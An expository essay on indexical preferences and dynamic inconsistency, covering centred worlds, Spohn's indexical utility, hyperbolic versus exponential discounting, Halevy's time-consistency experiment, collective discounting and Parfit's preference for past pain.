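# Indexical preferences and inconsistency over time

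## What an indexical preference is

An indexical preference is a preference whose content depends on the position of the person who holds it: who they are, what time it is for them, or which possible world they live in. Wanting a headache to be over now is an indexical preference, and so is wanting prize money to come to oneself and not to a stranger. Philosophers came to the subject by studying words like "I" and "now", economists by studying how people value a reward less the longer they must wait for it, and decision theorists by studying puzzles about copied people and tossed coins. In all of these, the holder's position changes while the preference, in one sense, stays the same. For example, "now" will refer to a different day tomorrow. So an agent can make a plan today and reject it tomorrow without having learned anything unexpected.

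The word "indexical" comes from the philosophy of language. Braun (2001), in *Indexicals*, defines an indexical roughly as an expression whose reference can shift from one context to another, as "you" does from one conversation to the next.

Suppose that on 1 November 2022, Anna Weber wants some money. She can express her wish as "I get $100 today" or as "Anna Weber gets $100 on 1 November 2022". Said by her on that day, both sentences describe the same event. But Spohn (2024) points out in *Indexical utility* that she is required to value them equally only if she is sure that today is 1 November. If she has lost track of the date, she may value them differently. She may also value them differently the next day, when "I get $100 today" refers to a payment on 2 November and the other sentence still refers to one on 1 November.

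### Why "I" and "now" matter to action

*The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (Perry, 1979) gives the classic argument that the two sentences differ in more than wording. Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He then stopped and fixed the sack, because he had come to believe "I am making a mess". The belief "John Perry is making a mess" would explain why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which brings the "I" back in. A man who believed he was de Gaulle would have stopped just as promptly on learning that de Gaulle was making a mess.

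Pointing at the right man is not enough either. In a variant with mirrors at the ends of the aisle, Perry sees his own reflection and takes it for the other shopper. He correctly believes that the man he sees is making a mess, but he would respond by speeding up to catch him.

"Now" has the same role in Perry's case of a professor who wants to be on time for a meeting that he knows starts at noon. At noon he is still sitting in his office, and then he suddenly gets up because he has realised that it is noon now. His wish and his belief about the starting time have not changed. Perry thinks that one could plausibly restate other indexicals using "I" and "now" ("That is Gilmore Lake" might become "What I see now in front of me is Gilmore Lake"), but that neither of these two reduces to the other.

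Some philosophers think the argument proves much less. Cappelen and Dever, in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), retell the supermarket story with no "I" in the crucial belief: a shopper hunts for Clark Kent, keeps passing Superman, and finally realises that Superman is Clark Kent. One name cannot replace the other in explaining what this shopper does either, so the supermarket case might just be an example of a familiar fact about names. Paul, in *First personal modes of presentation and the structure of empathy*, accepts much of this as a point about language, but holds that there is still a distinctive first-personal way of grasping a fact, somewhat as someone who has seen red has a distinctive way of knowing what it looks like. Millikan's *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990) denies that acting on a thing generally requires taking account of the relation that an indexical expresses.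 Perry maintains in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022) that some indexicals are essential, at least in the sense he originally meant.

The Superman story is less damaging than it looks, since the shopper can speak to Superman only because he already takes Superman to be the man in front of *him*. The dispute is also mostly about belief, and there are cases involving preferences in which nobody is ignorant of anything and no name needs replacing. Egan and Titelbaum give a simple example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022), in which A wants to lead and B wants to follow. A and B want different things and will behave differently, yet both favour exactly the same possible worlds, the ones in which A leads and B follows.

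### Centred worlds

In this literature, a possible world is a complete way for everything to go, including all of history. If preferences were only about which world is real, A and B would have the same preference. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, used a story about two gods to argue that worlds are too coarse to be the objects of desire. One god lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both know exactly which world they inhabit, and both want to inhabit that world and no other. Neither much cares which god he is. Suppose one of them starts wanting to be the god on the tallest mountain. He now wants something more, but it can't be a further fact about the world, because he already wanted one specific world.

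Lewis argues that distinguishing plain worlds more finely doesn't solve the problem, even if we add a second world just like the first except that the gods have swapped places. A god who knows he is in the unswapped world still doesn't know which of its two mountains he lives on.

The repair uses a device from Quine, who considered a cat that wants to get onto a roof to escape a dog. In a world with many similar cats, one may be safe on a roof while another is in a dog's jaws, so the world alone doesn't determine whether it is the one the cat wants or the one it fears. Quine suggested marking a point in the world. A centred world, as now usually defined, is a possible world with a marked time and a marked individual, written (w, t, i). The cat wants the centred worlds whose marked individual is a cat on a roof and fears those whose marked individual is a cat in a dog's jaws, and no centred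 world is of both kinds.

With this in hand one can write down the difference between Anna's two sentences. A utility function assigns numbers to possibilities according to how much an agent values them. If her preference is non-indexical, a function of worlds alone is enough:

U(w)

If it is indexical, the function needs the other two places:

U(w, t, i)

A non-indexical preference is the special case in which U(w, t, i) has the same value for every time t and person i within a given world w. "Anna Weber gets $100 on 1 November 2022" is true at all the centres of a world or at none of them, but "I get $100 today" can be true when the centre is Anna on 1 November and false when it is Anna on 2 November, or her brother on either day.

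Lewis said that this change does "very little" to decision theory. Probabilities and utilities attach to centred worlds instead of worlds, and the calculations stay the same. He illustrated this with Lingens, an amnesiac whom Perry had imagined lost in the Stanford library. Lingens has worked out that he is either in Stanford's library, where the way out is down, or in Harvard's Widener library, where it is up. He also knows that there is an amnesiac in each library.

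| What the two amnesiacs do | Outcome for Lingens if he is at Stanford | Outcome for Lingens if he is at Widener |
|---|---|---|
| Both go down | Good | Bad |
| Stanford goes up, Widener goes down | Bad | Bad |
| Stanford goes down, Widener goes up | Good | Good |
| Both go up | Bad | Good |

Each row is one sort of world. In the top and bottom rows, how well things go for Lingens depends on which man he is, so a single utility for the whole row would leave out what he is deliberating about.

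Perry preferred a different solution, which kept ordinary propositions as the things people believe and put the indexical element into the *state* of believing them. Every shopper who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is then in the same state, though each believes something about a different person. Lewis agreed that this works as well as his own scheme and objected only that it is more complicated. The choice makes little difference to questions about preference and planning, but centred worlds have the practical advantage that they can be used directly as inputs to a utility function.

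### How dated and indexical utility are related

Someone with an indexical preference still has to deal with calendars, so there must be some link between what "$100 in a week" is worth to her and what "$100 on 8 November" is worth. Spohn works it out for time. Let u(τ) be the utility of getting $100 τ days from now, and v(t) the utility of getting it on date t. If she is certain that t is τ days away, the two are equal:

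v(t) = u(τ)

If she isn't certain, then under two assumptions the dated utility is the expectation of the indexical one, that is, the average over the possible distances, each weighted by its probability:

v(t) = Σ p(t is τ days from now) × u(τ)

Suppose Anna values $100 today at 10 and $100 tomorrow at 9, and thinks today is equally likely to be 31 October or 1 November. Then $100 on 1 November is worth ½ × 9 + ½ × 10 = 9.5 to her.

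The formula depends on two simplifying assumptions. Spohn starts from a more general equation, in which each term is the utility of getting the money τ days from now *and* of today being the corresponding date, weighted by the probability that today is that date given that she gets the money on date t. To simplify the utilities, he assumes that today being one date rather than another has no value of its own in the problem, which would be false for someone who would be delighted to find that it was already Friday. To simplify the weights, he assumes that the dated fact is no evidence about what day it is now, which is reasonable for most dated facts.

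The mirror-image formula, with indexical utility as the average of dated utilities, looks just as natural, but Spohn shows that the two cannot in general both hold. They are compatible when the date is certain, or when the timing of the money makes no difference to its value. An example shows where the mirror image goes wrong. If Anna knows that she gets paid on 1 November, then "I get $100 today" tells her the date, so she can't treat it as independent of the date. (Spohn goes on to use the first formula in an argument for discounting the future at a constant rate.)

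Spohn thinks neither kind of utility is more basic than the other. A tax deadline matters on its date, and what one should do this afternoon follows from how far off that date is. Hunger works the other way. One wants food now, notices that it is noon, and so wants food at noon. In both cases, a belief about the current date or time links the two kinds of utility.

Uncertainty about the date is rare, as Spohn says, but the more important consequence of his distinction doesn't depend on it. Suppose that, whatever the date, Anna values $100 in a week at 10 and $100 in six days at 11. On 1 November she values a $100 payment due on 8 November at 10, and on 2 November she values the same payment at 11. Her preference about a particular dated event has changed only because a day went by, while her indexical preferences have stayed the same. Spohn compares a man who thinks at 11.55 p.m. "I have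 worked for 14 hours today", dozes for ten minutes and wakes with the same thought, which is now false because a new day has begun.

### Caring about oneself and caring about a described person

Anna cannot replace the "I" in her preference with a description of herself, however detailed. Wanting $100 to go to the woman with such-and-such a name, birthplace and fingerprints is a different preference. If her brother shared that preference, they would both want Anna to get the money. If he instead shared her *indexical* preference, he would want the $100 for himself, and they would be rivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of Hume and Heimson, a madman who believes he is Hume. Both men might want to have written Hume's *Treatise*. They want the same thing and live in the same world, but only Hume has what he wants.

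In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai approaches human selfishness by asking how one would design a selfish agent. One design Dai considers is to fix the agent's utility function when the agent comes into being and include in it a sufficiently detailed description of that agent. Dai adds that people can't become selfish this way, since nobody is born with such a description in their brain. A commenter suggests using a pointer instead, like a file offset in a computer's memory, which refers to different data if someone moves it to another machine. An indexical preference is like this pointer in that what it refers to depends on where it is, whereas a full description refers to the same person from anywhere.

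### "Now", "I" and "actual"

A preference about what is true "now" depends on the time. Lewis, writing during graduate admissions season, looked forward to the evening when he would sit by the fire and think that the chore was over. He wanted to be at a time after it ended. He already lived in a world where the chore ended on the Wednesday, but that did not yet comfort him.

A preference stated using "I" depends on who holds it. In ordinary life this seldom disrupts plans, because people wake up as the same person they were the night before. But it can disrupt them if several later people have a claim to be the person who made the plan.

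"Actual" is the least familiar of the three. Lewis likens a crusader who longs for a world free of needless suffering to a snob who longs for a smarter address. Both want a good location, the crusader among possible worlds and the snob among neighbourhoods. Lewis believed that other possible worlds are as real as this one, and that "actual" therefore works much as "here" does. The word can affect a plan even for someone who doesn't share that belief. Before a coin toss, an agent gives weight to both outcomes. Once it has seen tails, an agent that cares only about the actual world gives the heads case no weight. A bargain to pay a little on tails in return for a lot on heads can therefore look excellent to it before the toss and not worth honouring afterwards. The notation U(w, t, i) does not show this dependence, because it assigns a value to one world at a time. The dependence lies in how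 much weight the agent gives each world, and whether it still gives a world weight after learning that it isn't the actual one. So a preference can be indexical through "actual" even if it doesn't involve "I" or "now".

### When a change of preference is an inconsistency

People's preferences change often, and usually nothing is wrong with that. They are dynamically inconsistent only when an agent comes to reject a plan it earlier preferred, though nothing has happened that the plan did not allow for. Suppose a man decides in October to do his accounts on 1 November, when they will take an afternoon, rather than on the 8th, when they will take a whole day. On 1 November he has learned nothing new, but he now prefers the 8th. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes more generally how some preference structures lead people to make a series of decisions that serve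 their large, ongoing concerns very badly.

Hunger is different. Spohn notes that the utility of getting food now changes several times a day, depending on when one last ate. This is a change in the indexical preference itself, unlike the case of Anna's payment, where only the date moved. But someone who plans after lunch to have dinner at seven expects to be hungry by then, and approves in advance of eating. The later appetite carries out the plan. (A dieter who foresaw the hunger, resolved to sit it out and then ate anyway is another matter.)

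New information can also change a preference harmlessly. A family wants a picnic on Sunday, wakes to rain and goes to a museum. Their full plan was a picnic if dry and a museum if wet. A complete rule like this for what to do after each possible observation is a policy, and the family has kept to theirs. The change is harmless partly because what they do in the rain has no effect on how a dry Sunday would have gone. In the coin bargain, however, the gain on heads depends on the agent's willingness to pay on tails, so an agent that disregards heads abandons the policy it chose. A fair test in all these cases is whether the earlier self, told exactly what the later circumstances would be, would have approved of the later choice. The man with the accounts fails this test, because he knew in October what 1 November would be like.

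An agent is reflectively consistent at a given time if, by its own standards at that time, it would not choose to change its preferences or its way of deciding. Reflective consistency and consistency over time tend to go together, because an agent that foresees its later self overturning a good plan has a reason to alter that later self now, if it can do so easily. *Where do selfish values come from?* contrasts artificial agents with people. On the theories Dai discusses, an artificial agent would use its way of deciding to judge that same way of deciding, and would modify itself if it fell short. People judge themselves by something much harder to define, which Dai calls "normativity" or "philosophy", and they might conclude that a change in their values had been a mistake even though their present values give them no reason to undo it.

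### Theories of choice

Most theories of rational choice start from expected utility, the average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. They differ in which probabilities they use. In causal decision theory (CDT), an act's value depends on what the act would cause, given what the agent now knows. In evidential decision theory (EDT), it depends on what the act would be evidence for, given the same knowledge. Richard Jeffrey's theory, from which Spohn takes his general equation, is evidential and treats the utility of a proposition as its value as news. CDT and EDT prescribe different acts when an act is a sign of something it does not cause.

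An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) evaluates policies rather than single acts. It picks the policy that looks best before any observation, usually by a utility function over whole worlds that doesn't single out anyone as "I". It then follows that policy, whatever it has since observed.

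## Discounting the future from a moving present

When Anna's payment of 8 November came a day nearer, its value to her rose from 10 to 11. If the value of everything else she might receive had also risen by a tenth, she would still make the same choices as the day before. The passing of a day can change her plans only when it raises some values by a larger proportion than others, and economists have worked out exactly when this happens.

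Their usual model goes back to a 1937 article by Paul Samuelson. An agent gets some utility from what she consumes in each period, multiplies it by a weight that depends on the delay, and adds up the results. As Spohn notes, the model assumes that what she has in one period makes no difference to the value of what she has in another, and that her tastes stay the same. Let s be the date on which she does the evaluating, t the date of a reward, and u what the reward is worth on the day it arrives. Its value at s is then

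D(t − s) × u

where D is the discount function and D(0) = 1. "Now" enters the preference through s.

Some reasons for giving dates different weights don't involve "now". Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, gives the example of drinking champagne on 26 September, his birthday. He might care about that date because it is his birthday, and then its weight stays the same as it approaches, but if he cares about it because of how far away it is, its weight will probably grow. In the formula above, the birthday belongs in u and the distance in D. Strotz thought that economists had commonly overlooked the difference because they treated the present date as fixed in their theories.

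### A reversal in numbers

Suppose Anna has the hyperbolic discount function D(τ) = 1/(1 + 0.2τ), where τ is the delay in days. She can have either $100 on 1 December or $110 on 2 December, and a dollar is worth one unit to her on the day she gets it.

| Date of evaluation | Value of $100 on 1 December | Value of $110 on 2 December |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November | 14.3 | 15.3 |
| 21 November | 33.3 | 34.4 |
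| 26 November | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 30 November | 83.3 | 78.6 |
| 1 December | 100.0 | 91.7 |

For most of November she intends to wait for the larger sum. On the 26th she is indifferent, and from then on she wants the smaller one. She could have drawn up this whole table on 1 November, so nothing in it comes as news to her. (If she does draw it up, she can plan around her later self.)

Her preference reverses because she discounts a one-day wait more heavily when it starts sooner. A wait that starts today multiplies the reward's value by 1/1.2, or 0.83, while one that starts in 30 days multiplies it by 7/7.2, or 0.97. The extra $10 makes up for the wait only if this factor is above 100/110, or 0.91, so she prefers to wait when the choice is a month away but not when the day comes.

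Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, cite a 1994 study for the observation that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer the $100 once it is available today. Dean (2022), in *Time Preferences*, a set of lecture slides, describes an experiment with thirsty subjects. When they could have some juice now or twice as much in five minutes, 60% took the juice now. When the choice was between juice in 20 minutes and twice as much in 25, only 30% took the smaller amount. Dean points out that random changes of taste between the two times are unlikely to explain this, because they should push people in both directions.

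Economists mostly prefer a simpler function because the hyperbola is awkward to calculate with. In the "quasi-hyperbolic" version, the weights are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, ..., with β below 1, so the extra discount β applies only to the step from the present to the next period. With β = 0.9 and δ = 0.99 a day, Anna would prefer the $110 until 1 December, when it would be worth about $98 to her, compared with $100 for the immediate payment.

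### Strotz's condition

To find the discount functions that never produce a reversal, take a reward worth u₁ on date t and another worth u₂ on the following day. With τ = t − s for the distance to the first of them, the earlier reward is better when

u₁/u₂ > D(τ + 1)/D(τ)

The left-hand side never changes. On the right, τ counts down as the days go by. If D(τ + 1)/D(τ) has one value at one distance and another value at a second distance, we can pick two rewards for which u₁/u₂ falls between them, and the agent's ranking of those rewards will be different at the two distances. The only way to rule this out for every pair of rewards is for the ratio to be the same at all distances. Call it k. Then D(1) = k, D(2) = k², and in general

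D(τ) = k^τ

which is exponential discounting.

Strotz considered a person who spreads a limited stock of consumption over continuous time and can revise the plan at any moment. He proved that the revised plan always matches the original only if the discount function falls at a constant proportional rate. In his example, 1957 and 1958 must have the same relative importance in 1957 as they had in 1956. He called this "the harmony case." He guessed that most people start out overvaluing the near future, and that parents and social pressure teach them to plan as if they didn't.

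With an exponential rate, the agent in the example never changes her mind. If k is 0.9 a day, she prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth $99 to her now. She also prefers $100 in 30 days to $110 in 31, since their present values are $4.24 and $4.20. If k is 0.95, she prefers the $110 in both cases, by $104.50 to $100 for tomorrow and by $22.40 to $21.50 a month ahead. But an agent can be consistent without being sensible about the future. At a rate of 0.9 a day, she values $100 a year from now at less than a trillionth of a cent.

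An exponential discounter's preferences are still indexical, since a payment on a fixed date gains value for her every day. She avoids inconsistency because her discount factor splits in two:

k^(t − s) = k^(−s) × k^t

The date of evaluation appears only in k^(−s), which multiplies every reward equally and so does not affect any comparison. The remaining expression, k^t × u, does not refer to the present, so she ranks dated rewards exactly as someone with a non-indexical preference for earlier calendar dates would. An indexical preference therefore need not lead to inconsistency, provided that the reference to the present cancels.

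Lattimore and Hutter put this in a more general form. They let an agent's weights change with its age in any way at all, and write d(k, t) for the weight that the agent at time k gives to a reward at time t. They prove that the agent will keep to its plans in every possible environment if and only if, for each k, there is a number α(k) such that

d(k, t) = α(k) × d(1, t) for every t from k onwards

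To be consistent over time, an agent's later weights on the times still ahead must be proportional to its original weights on those times. If the weights depend only on how far away a time is, the agent must discount exponentially, which is Strotz's result. Many other patterns are consistent if the weights can also depend on the date itself. For example, an agent that cares equally about everything up to a fixed date and about nothing after it is consistent, though it doesn't discount exponentially.

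An agent that cares equally about the next few periods looks similar, but its horizon moves along with it, and the results can be very bad. Lattimore and Hutter imagine a game in which the agent may stop at any step and collect a reward, which grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. An agent that cares only about the current step and the next one always sees a larger reward one step away, so it keeps waiting, intending to stop at the next step, and never collects anything. An exponential discounter with k = 0.9 plans at the outset to stop at 3/4 and does so.

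Small departures from the condition do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter show that the agent's loss, measured by its first set of weights, has an upper limit that shrinks as its successive sets of weights become more similar. Rounding errors, for example, will not make a program that discounts exponentially wait forever.

### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

In many experiments on discounting, participants answer all the questions on the same day. They might choose between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, and between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31. Someone who chooses the $100 today and the $110 in 31 days prefers the earlier payment when both are near and the later one when both are further off. This doesn't show that in 30 days' time she will abandon her choice of the $110, because nobody has asked her then. Inferring that she will requires another premise, which *Time Consistency*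 (Halevy, 2015) made explicit.

Imagine asking someone three questions about waiting a week for money:

1. Today: how much would you need in a week to give up $100 today?
2. Today: how much would you need in five weeks to give up $100 in four weeks?
3. Four weeks from today: how much would you need in a week to give up $100 now?

Call the answers x₁, x₂ and x₃. There are three ways to compare them.

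| Property | Moment of evaluation | Payment dates | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | Stays the same | Move | x₁ = x₂ |
| Time invariance | Moves | Move with it | x₁ = x₃ |
| Time consistency | Moves | Stay the same | x₂ = x₃ |

Any two of these equations imply the third, and Halevy proves the same for payments of any size and any delay. People who infer a broken plan from a same-day reversal, as is commonly done, are therefore assuming time invariance, which Spohn identifies with constant indexical preferences. Under time invariance, stationarity and time consistency imply each other. Without it, either can fail alone. A student who doesn't yet trust the experimenter may demand a lot to delay a payment due today, but little to delay one from week four to week five, because if the payment is still on offer in week four, the experimenter must be reliable. She still thinks so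 in week four, so she keeps to her plan even though she has violated stationarity. Another student may choose to wait in both of today's questions, then take the earlier payment in week four because he is broke. His answers today satisfy stationarity, but he doesn't follow his plan.

The distinction also explains why exponential discounting has two well-known justifications. Tjalling Koopmans argued for it in 1960 from conditions on preferences at a single moment. Under his version of stationarity, if you prefer one stream of consumption to another, you should still prefer it when both start a period later and the same item is added at the start of each. Together with some technical conditions and one that lets you ignore whatever two streams have in common, this implies a constant discount rate. Strotz instead compared an agent with her later self. He assumed that utilities add up across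 periods, which Koopmans derived.

Stationarity is much less appealing than time consistency. The blog post *Time consistency and stationarity* gives an example in which you like wine occasionally but not every day. You had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, so you would like some today. You also know that you will drink wine in nine days, so you would rather not have any in ten. These preferences violate stationarity, but they are entirely reasonable. They are also time-consistent, because when the tenth day comes you will still want no wine that day.

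By Halevy's theorem, then, you must have violated time invariance, and formally you have, since today you want wine "now" and in ten days you won't. Yet your taste for wine hasn't changed, because at both times you like it after a day without it but not after a day with it. The post concludes that Halevy implicitly assumes separability, meaning that the value of a thing on one day doesn't depend on what happens on the days around it. Halevy states that the paper imposes no such restriction. Both have a point, because the proof works without separability, but unless we describe the options fully enough, including what came before them, a failure of time invariance doesn't show that a person's indexical preferences have changed.

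### Asking the same people twice

Halevy then ran the three-question experiment. The subjects were first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia, in compulsory tutorials, so picking up a later payment required no extra trip. Each student worked down a list of choices between $100 at the earlier date and an amount a week later that rose from $99 to $110 in $1 steps. The amount at which a student switched to the later payment gave x₁, and a second list, for weeks four and five, gave x₂. Four weeks later the students filled in a list again, without seeing their old answers, which gave x₃. Halevy paid a few students in each class according to these lists and the rest according to parallel lists based on $10.

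The main group knew from the start that a coin toss would decide whether the earlier or the later answers counted for weeks four and five. A cautious student might therefore have given the same answer twice just to reduce the risk. To check this, Halevy tested a second group, who knew that there would be another session (after five weeks, in their case) but not what it would involve, and whose later choices alone counted for that session's payment. The two groups gave broadly similar results on the $100 lists:

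| Which properties the choices satisfied | Main group (117 students) | Second group (59 students) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 | 22 |
| Time invariance only | 12 | 6 |
| Stationarity only | 25 | 12 |
| Time consistency only | 15 | 3 |
| None | 24 | 16 |

Between 45% and 58% of the students were time-invariant, depending on the group and on whether a gap of one dollar counts as a difference. Of these, 77% to 84% were also stationary.

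Anna, who discounts hyperbolically, belongs in the second row. Her indexical preferences are constant, but her plans fail because her discount rate varies with delay. Only 12 of the 61 time-inconsistent students in the main group fit that description, and 3 of those 12 leaned towards the present as she does. In the second group, 6 students fit it and 5 of them leaned towards the present. So eight of the 176 students behaved like the standard textbook example. Twice as many of the inconsistent students were stationary as were time-invariant, and all the stationary ones would have appeared consistent in an experiment conducted on a single day.

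Some of those students may not have been inconsistent in the sense that matters for planning. In the main group, 25 students took every immediate payment on one of the two lists that offered them, and only 4 of these students were time-invariant. Halevy suspects that many were short of cash. A student who is unexpectedly broke in week four has learned something since week zero, and she might well have approved of taking the money if she had known then. Halevy's measure can't distinguish her from a student who foresaw everything and changed her mind anyway, so the experiment probably overstates how common true dynamic inconsistency was among these students. Even without the extremely impatient students, though, a good number were stationary but still inconsistent.

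The results may not apply to things other than money. Students can spend money whenever they like, so a preference about when to receive it isn't quite a preference about when to enjoy something. Halevy discusses an experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger in which people were time-consistent about money but inconsistent about when to do tedious work. Halevy objects that these subjects made their first decisions about work in the laboratory and their later ones online, so more than the date had changed. Earlier experiments on money also gave conflicting results. Among those that Halevy surveys, the share of people who become more patient when both rewards are further away ranges from 17% to 54%, and one study, which followed the same people over time, found no evidence of hyperbolic discounting.

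### Two concerns with different rates

Exponential discounting keeps plans stable because k^(−s) cancels, but it cancels only if it multiplies everything. Suppose Anna discounts her own comfort by a factor of 0.9 a year and doesn't discount other people's welfare at all. She has a bond that will mature in ten years. She can then spend the money on herself, which will be worth 10 units of comfort on that date, or give it away, which will do others an amount of good that she values at 6.

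| Years until the bond matures | Value of spending it on herself | Value of giving it away |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 6 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 6 |
| 0 | 10 | 6 |

For five years she fully intends to be generous, and during the sixth she changes her mind. Yet each of her two concerns passes Strotz's test, since not discounting at all is just exponential discounting with k = 1. She would never reverse a choice between two comforts, or between two charities. Her total, however, is

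0.9^(−s) × 0.9^t × comfort + welfare

and here the factor containing s multiplies one term and not the other. As the date gets closer, her own comfort gains on everyone else's welfare. She could fix this by discounting comfort by calendar date, counting from some permanent year zero. That would satisfy Lattimore and Hutter's condition, but then she would have to care less about her comfort in 2040 than in 2030 even when looking back from 2050, which is not what impatient people are like.

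Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, study the same problem in groups. In their example, a couple, Constantine and Patience, enjoy the same things equally but have daily discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8. They choose by adding up their utilities. Ten units today give them 20 in total, and fifteen units tomorrow give them 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the ten. If both options are put off by a day, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait. The couple's combined discount factor is 0.65 for the first day but almost 0.80 for the eleventh, because by then nearly all of the total comes from Patience's utility.

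Jackson and Yariv prove that this happens whenever the members of a group share a utility function, at least two of them have different discount rates, and the group maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. In a large population whose discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group's weight on period t is exactly 1/(1 + t), a hyperbola. Anna's function, 1/(1 + 0.2τ), results from a more patient population, in which discount factor δ has density 5δ⁴. So her reversing preferences could be a sum of steady ones. Jackson and Yariv suggest that a single person may well be a collection of motives with different discount rates, which would explain why people are biased towards the present even if none of their motives is.

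The published version, *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015), gives a stronger, general theorem that if discount rates differ at all, every method of combining utilities must be time-inconsistent unless it ignores unanimous preferences or lets one member dictate. But Jackson and Yariv define time consistency as a property of a single ranking of consumption streams, close to Koopmans's conditions. This is what the previous pages called stationarity, with separability added. They note in a footnote that it is roughly equivalent to sticking to one's plans if the group is time-invariant, meaning that it evaluates streams the same way in every period.

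That condition matters because a couple need not meet it. Suppose that on day s, instead of going back to equal weights, they weight Patience's utility by 0.8^s and Constantine's by 0.5^s. Every comparison then comes out as it did on day 0, so they never break a plan, but after ten days Constantine's utility gets less than 1% of the total weight. The couple's inconsistency comes from resetting to equal weights every morning. That rule refers to "now", and the reference doesn't cancel out because their discount rates differ.

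The same arithmetic can also describe someone whose choices are consistent over time. Lattimore and Hutter mention, as does Dean, that a constant, known risk of dying is a reason to discount exponentially, with k as the chance of surviving each period. Someone who doesn't know how large the risk is must average over several values of k, which gives the same kind of curve as a group with mixed rates. But each day she survives is evidence that the risk is low, and updating on it shifts her weights exactly as needed to keep the couple consistent. Her choices on any one day look like Anna's hyperbola, but she never goes back on a plan. Halevy cites models of this kind as a possible explanation for the students who satisfied only time consistency.

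### An argument from not knowing the date

Strotz's case for a constant rate depends on thinking that reversals are a fault. Spohn offers an argument that doesn't mention them. It starts from the averaging formula for an agent who is unsure of the date. Suppose that date t is either τ days away, with probability x, or τ + 1 days away, with probability 1 − x. Writing v for dated utility and u for indexical utility, as before,

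v(t) = x × u(τ) + (1 − x) × u(τ + 1)

v(t + 1) = x × u(τ + 1) + (1 − x) × u(τ + 2)

The agent's discount ratio between the two dates is v(t + 1)/v(t). She knows that t is either τ or τ + 1 days away. If she knew it was τ days away, the ratio would be u(τ + 1)/u(τ), and if she knew it was τ + 1 days away, the ratio would be u(τ + 2)/u(τ + 1). Spohn sees no reason why her *rate* of discount should vary with her uncertainty about the date, so he assumes that the ratio must equal one of these two values.

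The rest is algebra. Set v(t + 1) equal to v(t) multiplied by u(τ + 1)/u(τ). The terms with x cancel, leaving

u(τ + 2)/u(τ + 1) = u(τ + 1)/u(τ)

Starting from the other value gives the same equation. Since τ could be any distance, the ratio is constant and discounting is exponential.

The averaging formula is reasonable, but the argument also depends on the extra assumption, which fails in a small example. Anna values $100 today at 10 and $100 tomorrow at 9, so when she thinks 31 October and 1 November are equally likely to be today's date, $100 on 1 November is worth 9.5 to her. If she values $100 the day after tomorrow at 8, then $100 on 2 November is worth 8.5. Her discount ratio between the two dates is 8.5/9.5, or about 0.895, which differs from both the 8/9 (0.889) she would have if she knew it was 31 October and the 9/10 (0.9) she would have if she knew it was 1 November.

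Whatever the numbers, the ratio under uncertainty is an average of the two ratios under certainty, with positive weights, so it lies strictly between them unless they are equal. Spohn's assumption is therefore true only of agents whose discount ratio is the same at both distances, which is what the argument is meant to prove. Spohn denies that this begs the question, on the grounds that the assumption is about dated utilities, not indexical ones, and that the averaging formula is essential to the argument. The formula is essential, but someone who values the three payments at 10, 9 and 8 has no reason to grant the assumption. She knows that the payment on 1 November is worth either 10 or 9 to her, depending on the date, and Spohn doesn't infer that she must value it at 10 or at 9. It is hard to see why her discount ratio should be any different.

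Spohn is unsure whether the new argument adds much to the old ones, and thinks it is interesting mainly for taking indexical utility seriously. The case for a constant rate therefore still rests on Koopmans's stationarity, which the wine drinker reasonably violates, and on Strotz's demand that the ranking of fixed dates should not reverse. Strotz's argument is better, but it will persuade only people who already object to reversals. One reason to object is that a trader could charge Anna for switching from the $100 to the $110 in early November and charge her again for switching back.

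## Preferring pain to be past

Strotz's condition on discounting applies only to future rewards. Someone can satisfy it, keep to every plan she makes, and still care very little about anything once it is over. Most people seem to treat pain this way. Philosophers call this attitude future bias, which is a preference for pains to be in the past and pleasures to be in the future.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives the standard example. A patient needs a safe but very painful operation. He can't have an anaesthetic because he has to cooperate with the surgeon, and afterwards a drug removes his memories of the last few hours. He wakes up in hospital and can't remember going to sleep. The nurse knows he is one of two patients but has forgotten which. One had a ten-hour operation yesterday, and the other will have a one-hour operation later today. Parfit imagines himself in this position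 and finds that he would much rather be the man who suffered for ten hours.

The drug makes the comparison fair, because without it the patient would have memories of yesterday's pain and nothing similar for today's. But Parfit's preference is the same in a second case without the drug, in which he either had five hours of pain yesterday, or had two hours yesterday and has another hour to come. In *Rationality and Time*, a 1983 lecture, he says that he could remember three days of severe pain in 1979 and that the memory didn't distress him at all. He thinks the bias does not extend to events that make us proud or ashamed.

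The patient's preference in the hospital case involves two indexicals, "I" and "now". He knows that one man had the long operation and another is about to have the short one, and he hopes that *he* is the first man. *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass* (Dougherty 2011) gives a simpler version with only one patient, so the only indexical that matters is "now". On Monday she learns that she will have either a four-hour operation on Tuesday or a two-hour operation on Thursday. Whichever she has, she won't remember it for several days afterward, but a calendar by her bed always shows the date. Suppose that an hour of past pain matters a tenth as much to her as an hour of future pain.

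| Day | Badness of the Tuesday operation | Badness of the Thursday operation |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 4 | 2 |
| Wednesday | 0.4 | 2 |
| Friday | 0.4 | 0.2 |

On Monday she hopes for Thursday's shorter operation, on Wednesday she hopes she has already had Tuesday's longer one, and on Friday she again prefers the shorter one. She is comparing the same two lives throughout, with the same pains on the same dates. If her preferences about pain didn't refer to the present, she would hope for the shorter operation all week.

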